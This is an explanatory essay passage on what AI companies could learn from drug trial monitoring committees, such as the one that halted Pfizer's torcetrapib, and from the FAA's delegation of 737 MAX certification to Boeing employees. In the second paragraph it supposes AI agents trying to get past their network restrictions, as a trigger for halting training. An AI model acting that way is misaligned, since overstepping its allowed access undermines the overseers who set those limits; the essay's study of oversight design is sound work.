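In December 2006 the committee for Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib counted 82 deaths among patients who took it with a standard cholesterol drug, and 51 in a group of similar size who took only the standard drug. If torcetrapib had made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The committee recommended stopping the trial. Pfizer did so and abandoned the drug, on which it had reportedly spent about $800 million.

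An AI company could copy two features of drug trial committees. Its committee would receive data that managers had not selected, and would agree in advance what result should make it recommend a stop. For example, it might recommend halting a training run if agents tried to get past their network restrictions more than a set number of times per million tasks. Automated records could make this much quicker than reviewing a drug trial. Medicine, however, has many statisticians with no stake in a particular drug, and its committee members are used to keeping results secret.

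Drug companies compete too, but a regulator can refuse to approve any company's drug. Medicine also has much better evidence, because a trial has a comparison group and its committee can count harms as they accumulate. An AI company can't measure the risk of catastrophe this way, because it would have to let catastrophes happen first.

### Boeing's own certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft to the company's own employees. The FAA did not have enough staff to check everything, and Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best. An AI company could use the same reasons to argue for certifying its own models.

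Software on Boeing's 737 MAX could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. A US House committee later blamed, among other things, pressure to compete with Airbus and conflicts of interest in the certification system. It cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of responding employees who did certification work said they perceived undue pressure.

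A British nuclear licensee's reviewers have no authority to act for ONR, which assesses the most important changes itself. Boeing's employees, by contrast, had partly taken the FAA's place. A government that accepted an AI company's committee as a substitute for inspection would take a similar risk, and might understand the product even less well than the FAA understood Boeing's.

In her interview with WBOI, Toner still counts aviation among the industries where outside auditing can work well, as long as the government at least certifies the auditors. Congress also kept the FAA's system after the crashes, but in December 2020 it required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do this work and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with them.
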